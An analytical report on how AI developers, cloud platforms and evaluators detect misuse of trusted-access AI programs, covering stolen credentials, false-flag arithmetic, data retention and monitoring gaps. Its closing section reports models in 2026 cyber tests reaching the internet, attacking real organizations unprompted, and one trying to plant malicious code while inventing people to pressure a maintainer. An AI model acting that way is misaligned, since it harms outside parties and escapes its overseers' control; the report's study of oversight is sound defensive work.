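Unusual volume can expose crude abuse. One account in the September report exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days and turned out to be a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. But users can spread their activity across many accounts. In a distillation campaign, outsiders collect a model's answers to train their own model. The largest known campaign against Anthropic, which the company attributes to Alibaba, peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day across more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 900 a day per account, which a busy automated coding tool could plausibly produce,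 so the developer has to connect the accounts before the volume looks unusual.

Users can easily disguise their location. In several of the biology and weapons cases, users in countries that Anthropic does not serve connected through rented servers or virtual private networks. Security testers often use the same tools for legitimate reasons, so an unexpected location is weak evidence against them.

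Someone who steals an approved user's API key also inherits the trust given to that user. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign against European political organizations entirely with stolen keys, mixing the traffic with the rightful owners'. Criminals with suspected links to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, stolen credentials are hard to find without monitoring for abnormal behavior. A sudden burst of exploit code would be abnormal for a retailer, but at a penetration-testing firm it might be mistaken for work on a new contract.

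Content monitoring can also miss unauthorized users whose requests contain nothing suspicious. The outsiders who reached Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor in April reportedly did not use it for cybersecurity, so a monitor that looked for attack code would have had nothing to flag. Only information about who was logging in, and from where, could have revealed them.

The sign of misuse specific to approved users is activity outside their stated purpose. In its September approval email, Anthropic limited the relaxed safeguards to the uses described in the application and warned that the member could lose access for activity outside them. How well a developer can check this depends on the application. An in-house red team's approved targets are mostly its own company's systems, so an attack on another company's server should stand out. But a testing firm approved to serve clients gets new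 legitimate targets with every contract. A stated purpose of "authorized penetration testing" would cover almost anything such a firm typed, and the program's published rules do not require it to give Anthropic a list of targets before each job.

There is some evidence about which patterns matter. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user's threat profile, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage. The score was only weakly related to the number of attack techniques an account used (a correlation of 0.27, where 1 would be a perfect match) and to technical skill (0.28).

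The best single marker was lateral movement, or moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. The highest-scoring user ran an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, and used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk accounts. That user stood out for using software that let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human direction.

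Anthropic has updated its detection systems with these findings, which should help detect misuse by ordinary accounts. It is less clear how much they help inside a trusted-access program, because the study included only accounts that Anthropic had already banned and did not compare them with honest security professionals. Authorized red teams also practise lateral movement and automate their attacks, so the features that best identified dangerous people in the general population may be part of an approved tester's normal work.

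### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when misuse is rare. Suppose a developer has 10,000 approved accounts, 10 of which are involved in misuse, and its detector catches 90% of those 10 but wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts. It would flag 9 accounts involved in misuse and about 100 honest ones. These numbers are invented, but the same calculation applies to any program.

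The detector flags 9 of the 10 misused accounts. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 honest accounts, or about 100. Only 9 of roughly 109 flags are right, which is about 8%. In general, if *p* is the share of accounts involved in misuse, *d* is the detection rate and *f* is the share of honest accounts wrongly flagged, then:

share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

If a second review keeps 90% of the true flags and only 5% of the false ones, an average of 8.1 true flags and 5 false ones remain, so about 62% are correct. But the reviewer wrongly clears some real cases, so the two stages together catch 81% of misused accounts, down from 90% with the first stage alone.

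| Scenario | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 misused accounts, detector only | 9 | about 100 | about 8% |
| 10 misused accounts, with second review | about 8 | about 5 | about 62% |
| 100 misused accounts, detector only | 90 | 99 | about 48% |
| 10 misused accounts, detector wrongly flags 10% of honest accounts | 9 | 999 | about 1% |

With 100 misused accounts instead of 10, about 48% of the same detector's flags are correct. The developer cannot tell which case applies because it does not know how many misusers it has missed. Better vetting also reduces the share of flags that are correct, even though it makes the program safer.

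The table includes the last row because a 1% false-flag rate may be too low for people whose approved work resembles an attack. Published error rates can also mislead because they usually count requests, not accounts. For example, Anthropic's CBRN classifier had a 0.05% refusal rate. If flags occurred at random at that rate, an honest account that sent 1,000 requests would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one. Real flags probably occur more often among people who work near the forbidden subject, and trusted-access programs admit those people.

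The second review in the example works well because its mistakes are independent of the detector's. Similarly, Cunningham and colleagues found that combining a probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe made different mistakes. A reviewer who checks whether a contract exists is using new evidence, while one who rereads the same transcript with the same question in mind may repeat the detector's error.

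### What a human investigator can add

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program requires by default that people be able to review automated safety flags. Anthropic does not offer the program to most customers on Amazon's Bedrock platform because Bedrock does not yet support such review. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* describes how the company's investigators handle misuse cases generally. They establish what the user was doing and how, then try to work out who was behind it.

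In a biology case from May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have altered the chikungunya virus, a mosquito-borne virus that causes severe pain and fever, in ways that affected how it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic's investigators kept looking after the block because the application suggested the researchers were civilians but placed the work at a military institute. They found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised where their requests came from and sent the ones Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.

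Human investigators also have a limited ability to judge a user's purpose. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists in its biology cases intended harm. It banned the two toxin researchers for breaking its rules on supported countries, so it could act without determining what the toxins were for. An approved biologist at a university in a permitted country would probably not have broken those rules. The investigator would then have to judge the purpose of the research, perhaps with help from someone who understands the laboratory's work.

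A good professional record does not rule out misuse either. One attacker in the September report claimed to have earned bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. An honest researcher could list similar bug reports on an application. In a separate espionage case, one operator had interned at a security company.

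For an approved tester, the most useful evidence is usually the target owner's permission, which the developer does not have. An investigator can ask the customer's administrator for the contract, or at least for confirmation that the project exists. This could clear many of the false flags in the example with little effort. It would work badly if the administrator were involved in the misuse or the user had forged the permission. The investigator would then need to contact the target's owner.

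### Tips from outside

Some leads come from outside the developer. Under its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic works with companies that search public forums and black markets for jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. It also pays researchers who report jailbreaks. The tips help Anthropic repair its classifiers, but often don't identify anyone who has misused the model.

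Other tips lead to particular users. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group, alerted Anthropic to a propaganda operation in the Central African Republic, which prompted a review. A Russian-speaking user was using Claude to produce material for a local radio station and passing it off as the work of local journalists. The project's reporting also independently confirmed who was involved. Most of the content looked normal for a local journalist, so knowing who was behind the station was more useful than rereading the scripts.

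Outside tips could be especially valuable for detecting misuse by approved users because other people can see what happens after the model answers. A company under attack can say whether it agreed to a test. A colleague may know that a tester is using the firm's account for private work. But a victim may not know that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one. Tips also tend to arrive after the damage has started, so a developer cannot rely on them as its main way to detect misuse.

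### Who has been caught so far

The people in the cases above used ordinary accounts, fraudulent accounts, resellers or stolen keys. Anthropic does not describe any of them as an approved member of a trusted-access program. In the cyber cases, it reports finding no malicious activity on its Fable or Mythos models. Project Glasswing partners were using Mythos during part of that period, so the finding is mildly reassuring about them, to the extent that Anthropic's detection is reliable. It is less reassuring about members of the Cyber Verification Program, who then had reduced safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models, because the attackers in the report also used models from those families.

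Criminals are trying to get this kind of access. The September report describes groups that seek access to restricted models through AI vendors, evaluators and trusted-access programs. One Russian-speaking group stole API keys for several companies' models from an AI vendor's automated testing system, then attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It tried more than a dozen routes to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and all of them failed. A group that obtained an approved member's credentials would start with the benefit of that member's good record.

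Threat reports can show how people misuse models, but not how much misuse goes unnoticed. Anthropic chose the September cases because they were notable or new. Guru and colleagues studied 832 banned accounts, chosen from a larger number because there was enough detail to analyze them, and did not report separately on approved users. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the researchers acknowledge that some of the rise may have come from better detection.

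Anthropic's program rules and OpenAI's announcements of Trusted Access for Cyber don't include a detection rate or a false-positive rate for approved members. A developer could estimate both by adapting the method that Anthropic used on its classifiers. It could pay testers to imitate misuse from approved accounts, with the account holders' consent, and count how many attempts the monitors flag. Reviewing a random sample of other approved accounts would give a rough estimate of how often the monitors flag honest members. The results would depend on how realistic the imitation was, but they would be better than the invented 90% and 1% in the example.

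## Who monitors when the developer cannot see how the model is used?

Most methods of detecting misuse need a stored record of what users asked and what the model answered. The developer may not have that record because it promised a customer not to keep one, because another company runs the model, or because the work takes place on a contractor's or evaluator's own systems. Someone else can sometimes see what users do in these cases, but may have no duty to look, or may not know enough about the users to tell an attack from an authorized test.

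### How developers lose sight of users

Under zero data retention, the developer's automated checks can still examine each prompt as it arrives. The policy also has exceptions. Anthropic keeps files uploaded through its Files API until the customer deletes them, and it caches some data for up to 24 hours when a customer asks for answers in a fixed format. An investigator would get only fragments from this data.

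Cloud platforms can hide more of a model's use from its developer. On Amazon Bedrock, Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs models in accounts that the models' developers cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. In April 2026, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described the monitoring as fully automated. AWS stored no prompts or answers, and nobody read them. AWS might share anonymized statistics from its classifiers with the developer, who could then see that misuse was rising but not which customer to investigate.

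When another company builds a product on a model, the developer may receive every request without knowing which of the product's customers sent it. When a developer gives access to a contractor, the contractor knows which of its staff should have logins. An evaluator that runs tests on its own network can see which machines the model reaches, while the developer may see only what the model wrote.

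### What Anthropic and OpenAI require

Anthropic requires data retention for everyone in its Cyber Verification Program, with one stated exemption. An organization that already has permission to use the Claude Fable or Mythos models without retention can also use the program without it, but only for its own internal security. Anthropic still requires retention for defensive products that members build for their customers.

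The exemption is partly a stopgap. Anthropic is introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), a system that lets customers store the record themselves. Anthropic has promised eligible customers zero retention on its Fable models until EFS is ready. For now, some vetted security teams can have both reduced safeguards and no stored record. Real-time classifiers can still block some of what the program forbids, but Anthropic cannot review a month of a member's work. Anthropic may accept this because it designed EFS with banks and other large companies that it knows well, but someone who stole a login from one of those companies would benefit from the same arrangement.

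Members who use Claude through Google Cloud's Agent Platform have to turn on data sharing with Anthropic separately for each model and location, and accept an extra contract with Google.

Only organizations with a retention exemption can currently use the program through Amazon Bedrock, and the others have to wait for EFS. Anthropic's reason is that Bedrock lacks human review. AWS's *Data retention* does describe review by AWS staff, but it lists only the Fable models as requiring it. The program covers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet, so the review may not yet exist for the models that members use. For now, this nearly reverses Anthropic's default, because the only members on Bedrock are those exempt from keeping a record.

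OpenAI also limits its most permissive models where it has little visibility into their use. A security team that wants both complete secrecy and the strongest attack tools may have to give up one of them.

### Amazon, Google and Microsoft

AWS has changed its rules twice in 2026. When Claude Fable 5 came out in June, AWS made customers agree to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic, which required 30 days of retention and human review. Securosis, a security research firm, complained that "the neutrality is gone" and that Bedrock had turned from a broker into a passthrough. InfoQ (2026) described a rule letting a company's administrators forbid retention in all its accounts, apart from approved exceptions. AWS rejects requests to Fable from zero-retention accounts it has not approved, so most customers could avoid the monitoring only by giving up the model.

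AWS has since taken over the review. According to a later version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, runs automated checks on it and lets its staff read what the classifiers flag. It does not share the content with Anthropic. Customers eligible for EFS have zero retention until 31 December 2026.

This keeps client data away from the developer, but it also splits the knowledge useful for detecting misuse between two companies. AWS knows the customer's cloud account and can read a flagged conversation. Anthropic's investigators follow particular attackers across accounts, and the company knows what each member of its program applied to do. An AWS reviewer could easily clear a conversation that Anthropic would have recognized as part of a larger campaign.

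At Google, the developer remains more involved. A customer that accepts Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum* instructs Google to store its prompts and outputs outside the customer's account for up to 30 days. Google can review them with automated tools and, where necessary, human readers. Resellers must put equivalent terms in many of their customers' contracts. Google and the developers both run automated tools on the stored data, and customers who want Fable 5 or Mythos 5 must agree to share it with Anthropic. Anthropic says the retained data stays in Google's cloud, so Anthropic's tools probably examine it there.

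For its own permissive security model, Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive), Google keeps the logs inside the customer's environment. Google's software can break the text into anonymized fragments and look for patterns of use, but Google staff may read flagged prompts only if the customer uses Google's standard online terms. Customers with a master agreement are exempt from this review by default. Larger organizations usually negotiate such agreements, so human review may be weakest for the accounts with the most users.

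*Claude in Microsoft Foundry* explains that Anthropic runs the Claude models offered through Foundry, either on Microsoft's Azure infrastructure or on its own, and reviews flagged content. For the models that Microsoft sells directly, including OpenAI's, Microsoft monitors use and does not make prompts available to OpenAI. Customers with special approval can turn off storage and human review. Automated checks may continue, and if they find severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict access or ask the customer to turn human review back on.

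The table gives the default rules, before any exemption.

| Platform and models | Who keeps the record | Who reviews it | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock: Claude Fable | AWS, all traffic, up to 30 days | AWS software, then AWS staff if flagged | AWS |
| Amazon Bedrock: most OpenAI models | AWS, flagged traffic only, up to 30 days | AWS software | AWS |
| Google Cloud: Claude Mythos and Fable, Opus and Sonnet inside Anthropic's program, OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna | Google, all traffic, up to 30 days | Google's and the developer's software, then Google staff if flagged | Google |
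| Google Cloud: Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Google, inside the customer's environment, up to 30 days | Google software; Google staff only under standard online terms | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry: Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic's software, then its reviewers if flagged | Anthropic, for access to its program |
| Microsoft Foundry: models Microsoft sells directly, including OpenAI's | Microsoft, a sample once its software detects signs of abuse | Microsoft software, then Microsoft staff if necessary | Microsoft |

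Developers keep some influence even where a cloud platform does the monitoring. Google exempts a project from logging only with the developer's approval, and AWS makes similar decisions together with the developer. A developer can also ask the platform to remove a whole model, but that would cut off every user to stop one dishonest customer. According to InfoQ, Anthropic asked AWS to revoke Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users after the US government's export order in June.

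Customers also have a role in monitoring and response. AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock* makes AWS responsible for incidents in the Bedrock service itself, while the customer shares responsibility for security in the cloud and controls the protections it sets up. The customer would probably be mostly responsible for dealing with a stolen login. Anthropic recommends that Foundry customers log their own activity for at least 30 days, but a customer that ignores this recommendation may have nothing to examine when something goes wrong.

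### A product maker that takes no part

Cursor makes a coding tool that runs on models from several developers. Its business customers can apply for Anthropic's program from inside the tool, and their administrators can choose which groups of employees get the less restricted models. But Cursor's *Cyber Safeguards* says that any agreement is between the customer and Anthropic, and that Cursor "is not a party to the program" and takes on none of its obligations. Cursor also warns customers that it cannot honor zero retention for these requests.

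The disclaimer leaves a smaller gap than it might seem to, because Anthropic vets the customer directly and can keep and check the requests sent to its own API. If Cursor had also promised secrecy, monitoring would have been harder.

Anthropic could still miss misuse under this arrangement, because Cursor lets people use several models in the same conversation and the retention rule applies only to the model with reduced safeguards. A user could plan an attack with one company's model and ask Claude only for the exploit code. Anthropic would have a record of the code but might know nothing about the plan. Cursor is best placed to connect the two, but it has not accepted a duty to do so, and its privacy settings may prevent it from keeping the rest of the conversation.

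### Why customers want secrecy

Some customers have strong reasons to refuse to let a developer keep their data. Lawyers' prompts may contain privileged advice, and a drug company's may contain safety reports that only certain employees are allowed to read. Many customers told Anthropic that only their own staff can be allowed to review flagged material. Customers also have to notify clients and rewrite contracts each time another company starts storing sensitive data.

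Security researchers' prompts may describe flaws that nobody has repaired yet, so a thief who stole the logs could use them to attack other systems. Academics with unpublished results also have reason to worry about who can read their prompts. Partners in Project Glasswing asked for confidentiality from the start, and Anthropic wrote it into their agreements. This limited what outsiders could learn about cyber threats. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Anthropic loosened the terms in May so that partners could share that information, after a member of Congress had asked it to reconsider.

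Privacy law is another obstacle, though companies sometimes exaggerate it. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* describes storing proprietary data as a violation of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The GDPR protects personal data, and it allows companies to store such data if they have a legal basis and keep it no longer than necessary. A company still has to justify the storage and control who processes the data, which is harder with a foreign developer. In July, InfoQ (2026) quoted a practitioner on Reddit whose client, a large Dutch bank, did not allow Claude through Microsoft Foundry because of such concerns. At the time, Foundry had no European data zone for Claude, and flagged content could leave Azure. According to Anthropic's current documentation, flagged content from models hosted on Azure stays there.

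According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review*, Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the model because of the 30-day retention rule, even though its own staff may read flagged prompts from its cloud customers. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Balks at Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 Data Retention Policy* reported that Anthropic could keep flagged material for up to two years.

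### Letting customers hold the logs

EFS is Anthropic's attempt to meet these objections while keeping a record of prompts and answers. That record can stay in the customer's own cloud account, under encryption keys the customer controls. Anthropic's software searches a moving window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and for stolen or leaked credentials. It sends any flags straight to the customer, whose staff investigate them. Customers can choose the storage, the keys and the fully automated review separately.

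The Stack reported that OpenAI introduced a similar policy about a month earlier. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* calls this policy Private Safety Processing.

Because the system keeps a record, it can still detect misuse that builds up over many sessions. The customer also knows things that the developer doesn't. For example, a bank's security office can find out in minutes whether an employee's penetration test has approval. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that nobody at Anthropic reads the flags, so the customer has to provide staff to review them.

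This creates a particular problem for trusted-access programs such as the Cyber Verification Program, where the security team that would normally investigate alerts is usually the group with special access. FIS, a financial technology company that helped Anthropic test Mythos, says that EFS will send flags directly to its security team. If a penetration tester misuses the model, the alert may go to that tester's colleagues, or even to the tester. Companies could avoid this by sending flags about the security team to an internal auditor or a compliance officer.

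A dishonest employer is harder to deal with. Anthropic's announcement of EFS mentions no requirement that customers investigate a flag or report the result. A small testing firm that secretly worked for criminals could ignore every alert, and an administrator who controls the storage might be able to delete the evidence. Separate storage could also make it harder to connect activity across customers, which was necessary to find some of the largest campaigns against Anthropic.

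### Automated review without human readers

Some cloud customers already have automated monitoring without human review. This keeps employees from reading confidential text and can still block clear violations. But software has trouble judging the dual-use requests that trusted-access programs allow. Anthropic says human review of flags helps confirm real misuse and clear false positives. Without it, the company has to either restrict honest customers based on automated flags alone or leave ambiguous cases alone.

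Running the monitor in a secure enclave could provide stronger privacy. An enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's operator should not be able to read, and it can give outsiders cryptographic proof of which program is running inside. The monitor could read a customer's prompts and release only a score or an alert. The customer could check beforehand that the monitor was the agreed program, and would no longer have to rely on the developer's promise that nobody would read the prompts.

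The enclave would not make the monitor better at recognizing misuse. The monitor would miss any new kind of attack that it had not been set up to detect, and nobody could search the conversations later unless the enclave also stored them. An investigator who got only an alert would need other evidence, such as the customer's contract with the target.

### Tests on an evaluator's own systems

Enclaves might also help when an evaluator has deep access to a model's internals. The developer does not want the weights to leak, and the evaluator may not want the developer to see its test questions, because the developer could train the model to pass them. In a sealed environment that neither side can fully inspect, the evaluator could run its tests and release only agreed results. But the developer would have no detailed record of what the evaluator asked the model to do, so it would depend on the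 evaluator to notice a stolen login or a researcher who had gone beyond the agreed tests.

The break-ins from Irregular's test environment, which Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, illustrate the difficulty of monitoring use that the developer cannot see. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler counts six affected runs across the three incidents, with four of the runs involving the same organization. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar problem on 21 July.

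In a fully sealed test, Anthropic might not have had any transcripts to review, and only Irregular could have found them. A log of outgoing network connections therefore matters more in sealed tests, because it could show, without revealing the evaluator's questions, that a model had reached the internet.

### The unauthorized use of Claude Mythos Preview

The outsiders who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 were members of a private Discord chat. According to Fortune (2026), they gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model's limited release, partly because one of them worked for a third-party contractor.

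The group was still using the model regularly when Bloomberg published the story on 21 April. Bloomberg had learned of it from a person who asked to remain anonymous for fear of reprisal, and had seen documents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that Bloomberg also saw screenshots and a live demonstration, so the access apparently still worked while Bloomberg was checking the account.

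The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic was investigating access through a vendor's environment and had found no evidence of any effect on its core systems. Anthropic had revoked the access by the following week.

Bloomberg's anonymous source said the group did not use Mythos for cybersecurity, but the source may have had reasons to make the group look harmless. Anthropic's September threat report gives the claim some support, because none of its cyber cases involved malicious use of Mythos.

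The vendor was probably in the best position to notice the unauthorized access first. It should have known which of its workers needed the model, and it could have compared them with the people logging in. Anthropic would have found this harder. If it could see the traffic, it could have asked why the vendor's environment was sending requests unrelated to the vendor's work, but on the first day of a new program it had no earlier pattern of use to compare them with. Its public statement, quoted by Reuters, referred to a "report" of unauthorized access, which suggests that it may have learned of the problem from outside, though it could also have had an internal alert.

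EFS might not have changed this. If the vendor had been the customer, any flag about leaked credentials would have gone to the organization whose controls had failed. Developers could reduce this risk by asking for information about logins even when they agree not to see prompts. Anthropic already separates the two for Claude models hosted on Azure, where flagged prompts stay on Microsoft's infrastructure while identifiers and classifier scores go to Anthropic's systems.

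## What are researchers and evaluators responsible for?

Evaluators have to protect what a developer gives them and supervise the tests they run. In a May 2026 report for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues made the fullest published attempt to divide the duties between evaluators and developers. They ran three online workshops in late 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including evaluators, security specialists and developers' staff. Google funded the work, though the report carries a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's.

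The report covers tests of closed models by evaluation companies and independent researchers. It deals with harm that people cause, deliberately or by mistake, but not harm from a model's own behavior. Within three months, two developers and a government institute had disclosed that models under test had attacked real organizations without anyone telling them to. The report's division of duties, though the best documented, therefore only partly covers the best-documented failures of outside testing.

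### Seven risks and two kinds of access

Hurel and colleagues sort the security risks of outside access into seven categories. They treat weaponization, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the other risks. Their access-risk matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. The table shows two of the matrix's eight rows.

| Risk | What happens | Query access | Write access to internals |
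|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone gets a working copy, by taking the weights or training an imitation on the model's answers | Medium | Medium |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about how the developer trained the model to build a similar one | Low | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | Someone gets past the safeguards | High | High |
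| Accidental exposure | A mistake reveals sensitive information about the model | Low | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Someone obtains an evaluator's login | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access outlasts the project and someone exploits it | Medium | High |
| Weaponization (outcome) | Someone uses the model to do real harm | Medium | High |

A high rating means the access is a main way of carrying out the attack, which would be much harder without it. A medium rating means the access helps meaningfully, and a low rating means it helps only a little or indirectly. The ratings describe how useful the access would be to an attacker, not how often evaluators misuse it. Hurel and colleagues based these expert judgments on published research, reported incidents and the workshops. They call the ratings indicative and recommend collecting data from real evaluations to correct them.

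Query access is rated high only for safety bypass, because users search for gaps in a model's safety training through prompts, for example by studying which requests it refuses. Theft is rated medium because of distillation. Persistence is also medium, because longer access lets someone collect more answers. Credentials are medium because evaluators may leak or share them, and weaponization is medium because others could use a working jailbreak that a team writes up. Reconstruction is rated low because probing a model reveals little about how the developer built it. Accidental exposure, where a team might accidentally reveal a weakness in the safeguards, is also low. Manipulation does not apply because prompts don't change the model.

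Write access lets a user change the model by fine-tuning it or altering its safety controls. Four risks are rated high: the user could plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for harmful behavior), train the safeguards away, use the altered model to cause harm, and keep changing it if nobody closes the access afterward. Three risks are rated medium. Someone could steal the weights with the safeguards already removed, an experiment can accidentally expose behavior that nobody expected, and a stolen login may lead to wider privileges.

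The importance of the high ratings depends on whose copy of the model the user is changing. If a developer gives a researcher a separate copy to fine-tune, a backdoor in it does not affect ordinary customers unless somebody moves that copy into the public service.

The matrix has no row for a model whose safeguards the developer has switched off, although query access to one could be enough to do serious damage. Some of the supporting examples also fit their categories loosely. Hurel and colleagues illustrate access persistence with a contractor that left a folder of guidance for fine-tuning Anthropic's models open to anyone, but this example would fit accidental exposure at least as well.

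### The evaluator's side of the table

The table of controls in Hurel and colleagues' report has 21 entries, covering technical, procedural and contractual measures for each of seven risks. It assigns no entry to the evaluator alone. The developer is responsible for all seven technical entries, while six of the seven procedural entries and all seven contractual ones are marked as joint. The remaining procedural entry, under capability reconstruction, makes the developer alone responsible for deciding who needs to know what and for reviewing the pattern of queries.

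When the model runs on the developer's servers, it makes sense for the developer to do the technical work, because only the developer can make a login expire or limit an interface to one task. The evaluator's duties are included in the joint entries. The table below lists each of these duties separately, next to a related measure from the same report.

| Duty | What the evaluator does | What the developer provides |
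|---|---|---|
| Protect credentials | Trains staff and has its security assessed before access begins | Multi-factor login and hardware keys |
| Look after transcripts | Sets rules for storing, sending and keeping them, and destroys data as the contract requires | Environments that block exports |
| Screen staff | Checks the people who will have access | Access tiers that depend on clearance or the scope of the test |
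| Work within scope | Requests only the access the test needs, and does not collect outputs to train an imitation | Interfaces limited to the agreed task |
| Report breaches | Tells the developer about leaks and stolen logins | Tools that detect data leaving the environment |
| Disclose dangerous abilities | Tells the developer within an agreed number of hours | Agreed legal protection for good-faith research |
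| Return access | Follows a checklist when a project or a job ends | Credentials that expire automatically |

Evaluators' duty to protect their transcripts is easy to underrate. Their files may contain working jailbreaks, dangerous answers and a list of weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidentally exposing evaluation results as high, even though they consider evaluation access one of the least risky kinds overall.

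Each contract sets its own deadline, in hours, for the disclosure duty. A short deadline would make sense when the public can already use the ability through a released model. Before release, the developer has more time to respond, but it still needs the result before deciding whether to launch.

The table of controls has no row for model manipulation, although it is the risk most specific to write access. The nearest measure is isolated fine-tuning, which the table lists under jailbreaks. A contract for a fine-tuning project would have to add its own terms, such as who deletes the altered model when the project ends and whether the researcher must report it if training weakened the model's safeguards.

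### What "joint" leaves open

A joint duty requires both parties to care about something without establishing who must act first or who is accountable if neither acts.

Dormant accounts are a simple example. The evaluator knows when a tester has left, and the developer can disable the tester's login. If the contract only requires both to identify unused accounts, the evaluator may assume that the developer's software has already closed the account, while the developer may assume that the evaluator would have reported a departure. The login then keeps working even though both have acted reasonably. A better clause would require the evaluator to report departures the same day and make the developer responsible for any login that stays open after that.

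Responsibility for reviewing session logs is harder to divide, because the developer can recognize an attempt to extract the model, but only the evaluator knows whether a strange request was part of the test plan. The evaluator may also want to keep its test questions from the developer. The contract could have the evaluator review the logs first and let the developer ask about specific sessions, but a dishonest evaluator would then be reviewing its own conduct.

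Hurel and colleagues acknowledge some of this. They call for agreed standards on how to grant, monitor and revoke access, and for more discussion of how the two sides should respond to an incident together. They published that recommendation in May, when at least one serious incident had already happened and neither party knew about it.

### Tests that reached real systems

In July and August 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that models had attacked real systems during cybersecurity tests. Meta made a similar disclosure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These were failures of supervision rather than misuse by a person. No tester told a model to attack an outside organization, and none of the disclosures describes an approved user abusing their access. In each case below, the models found a route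 to the internet that the testers had left open by mistake, allowed on purpose or failed to secure.

| Test | Who set it up | Who was watching | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular's exercises for Anthropic, from January | Irregular built the exercises, and Anthropic wrote the instructions to the model | Anthropic mostly checked samples of transcripts afterward | Anthropic, in July and August |
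| AISI's own test, 25–28 July | AISI | AISI's general security monitoring | AISI's security team |
| OpenAI's internal test, July | OpenAI | OpenAI's general security monitoring | Hugging Face on its own systems, then OpenAI |

Irregular's exercises are the clearest test of a shared duty. The test environment was connected to the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Neither company knew about the connection, though either could have found it by checking the connections before a run or reading the network logs. According to Anthropic's later assessment, each affected run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of work, so anyone watching live would have had plenty of time to stop it.

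Anthropic began its review on 23 July, identified three incidents by the next day, and notified Irregular and the affected organizations on 27 July. The two organizations it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts for an independent investigation by METR, Anthropic found that its first search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. That incident was from January and had gone unnoticed for about seven months. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

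OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from Irregular's environment. According to OpenAI (2026), Irregular told OpenAI about this on 29 July, two days after Anthropic had contacted Irregular. Irregular paused the evaluations, added safeguards and began writing a white paper on running such tests safely. An evaluator that works for several developers may be the only party able to see that one mistake has affected them all, so it should have a duty to warn every customer. Hurel and colleagues recommend sharing incident information across the industry, but the duty they propose to report a breach is a term in an agreement between one developer and one evaluator.

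Anthropic said it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". We know who will act only because Anthropic volunteered after the damage was done. Another developer could have blamed the evaluator's mistake, and a contract that described the duty as joint would not have made clear which side had to act.

### One organization in charge

AISI set up, ran and monitored the test itself. It was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models in 122 runs. It had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and deliberately allowed internet access so that the models could download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of the runs. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a model tried to insert malicious code into a public software project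 and invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused.

AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. The quick shutdown suggests an advantage to having one organization in charge, because nobody had to work out who was responsible. But the team relied on general security monitoring, and AISI says a monitor built for the test could have flagged or blocked the activity sooner. AISI had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and acknowledges that it did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved. It is now adding live monitoring and narrower network controls, and its staff must justify internet access instead of getting it by default.

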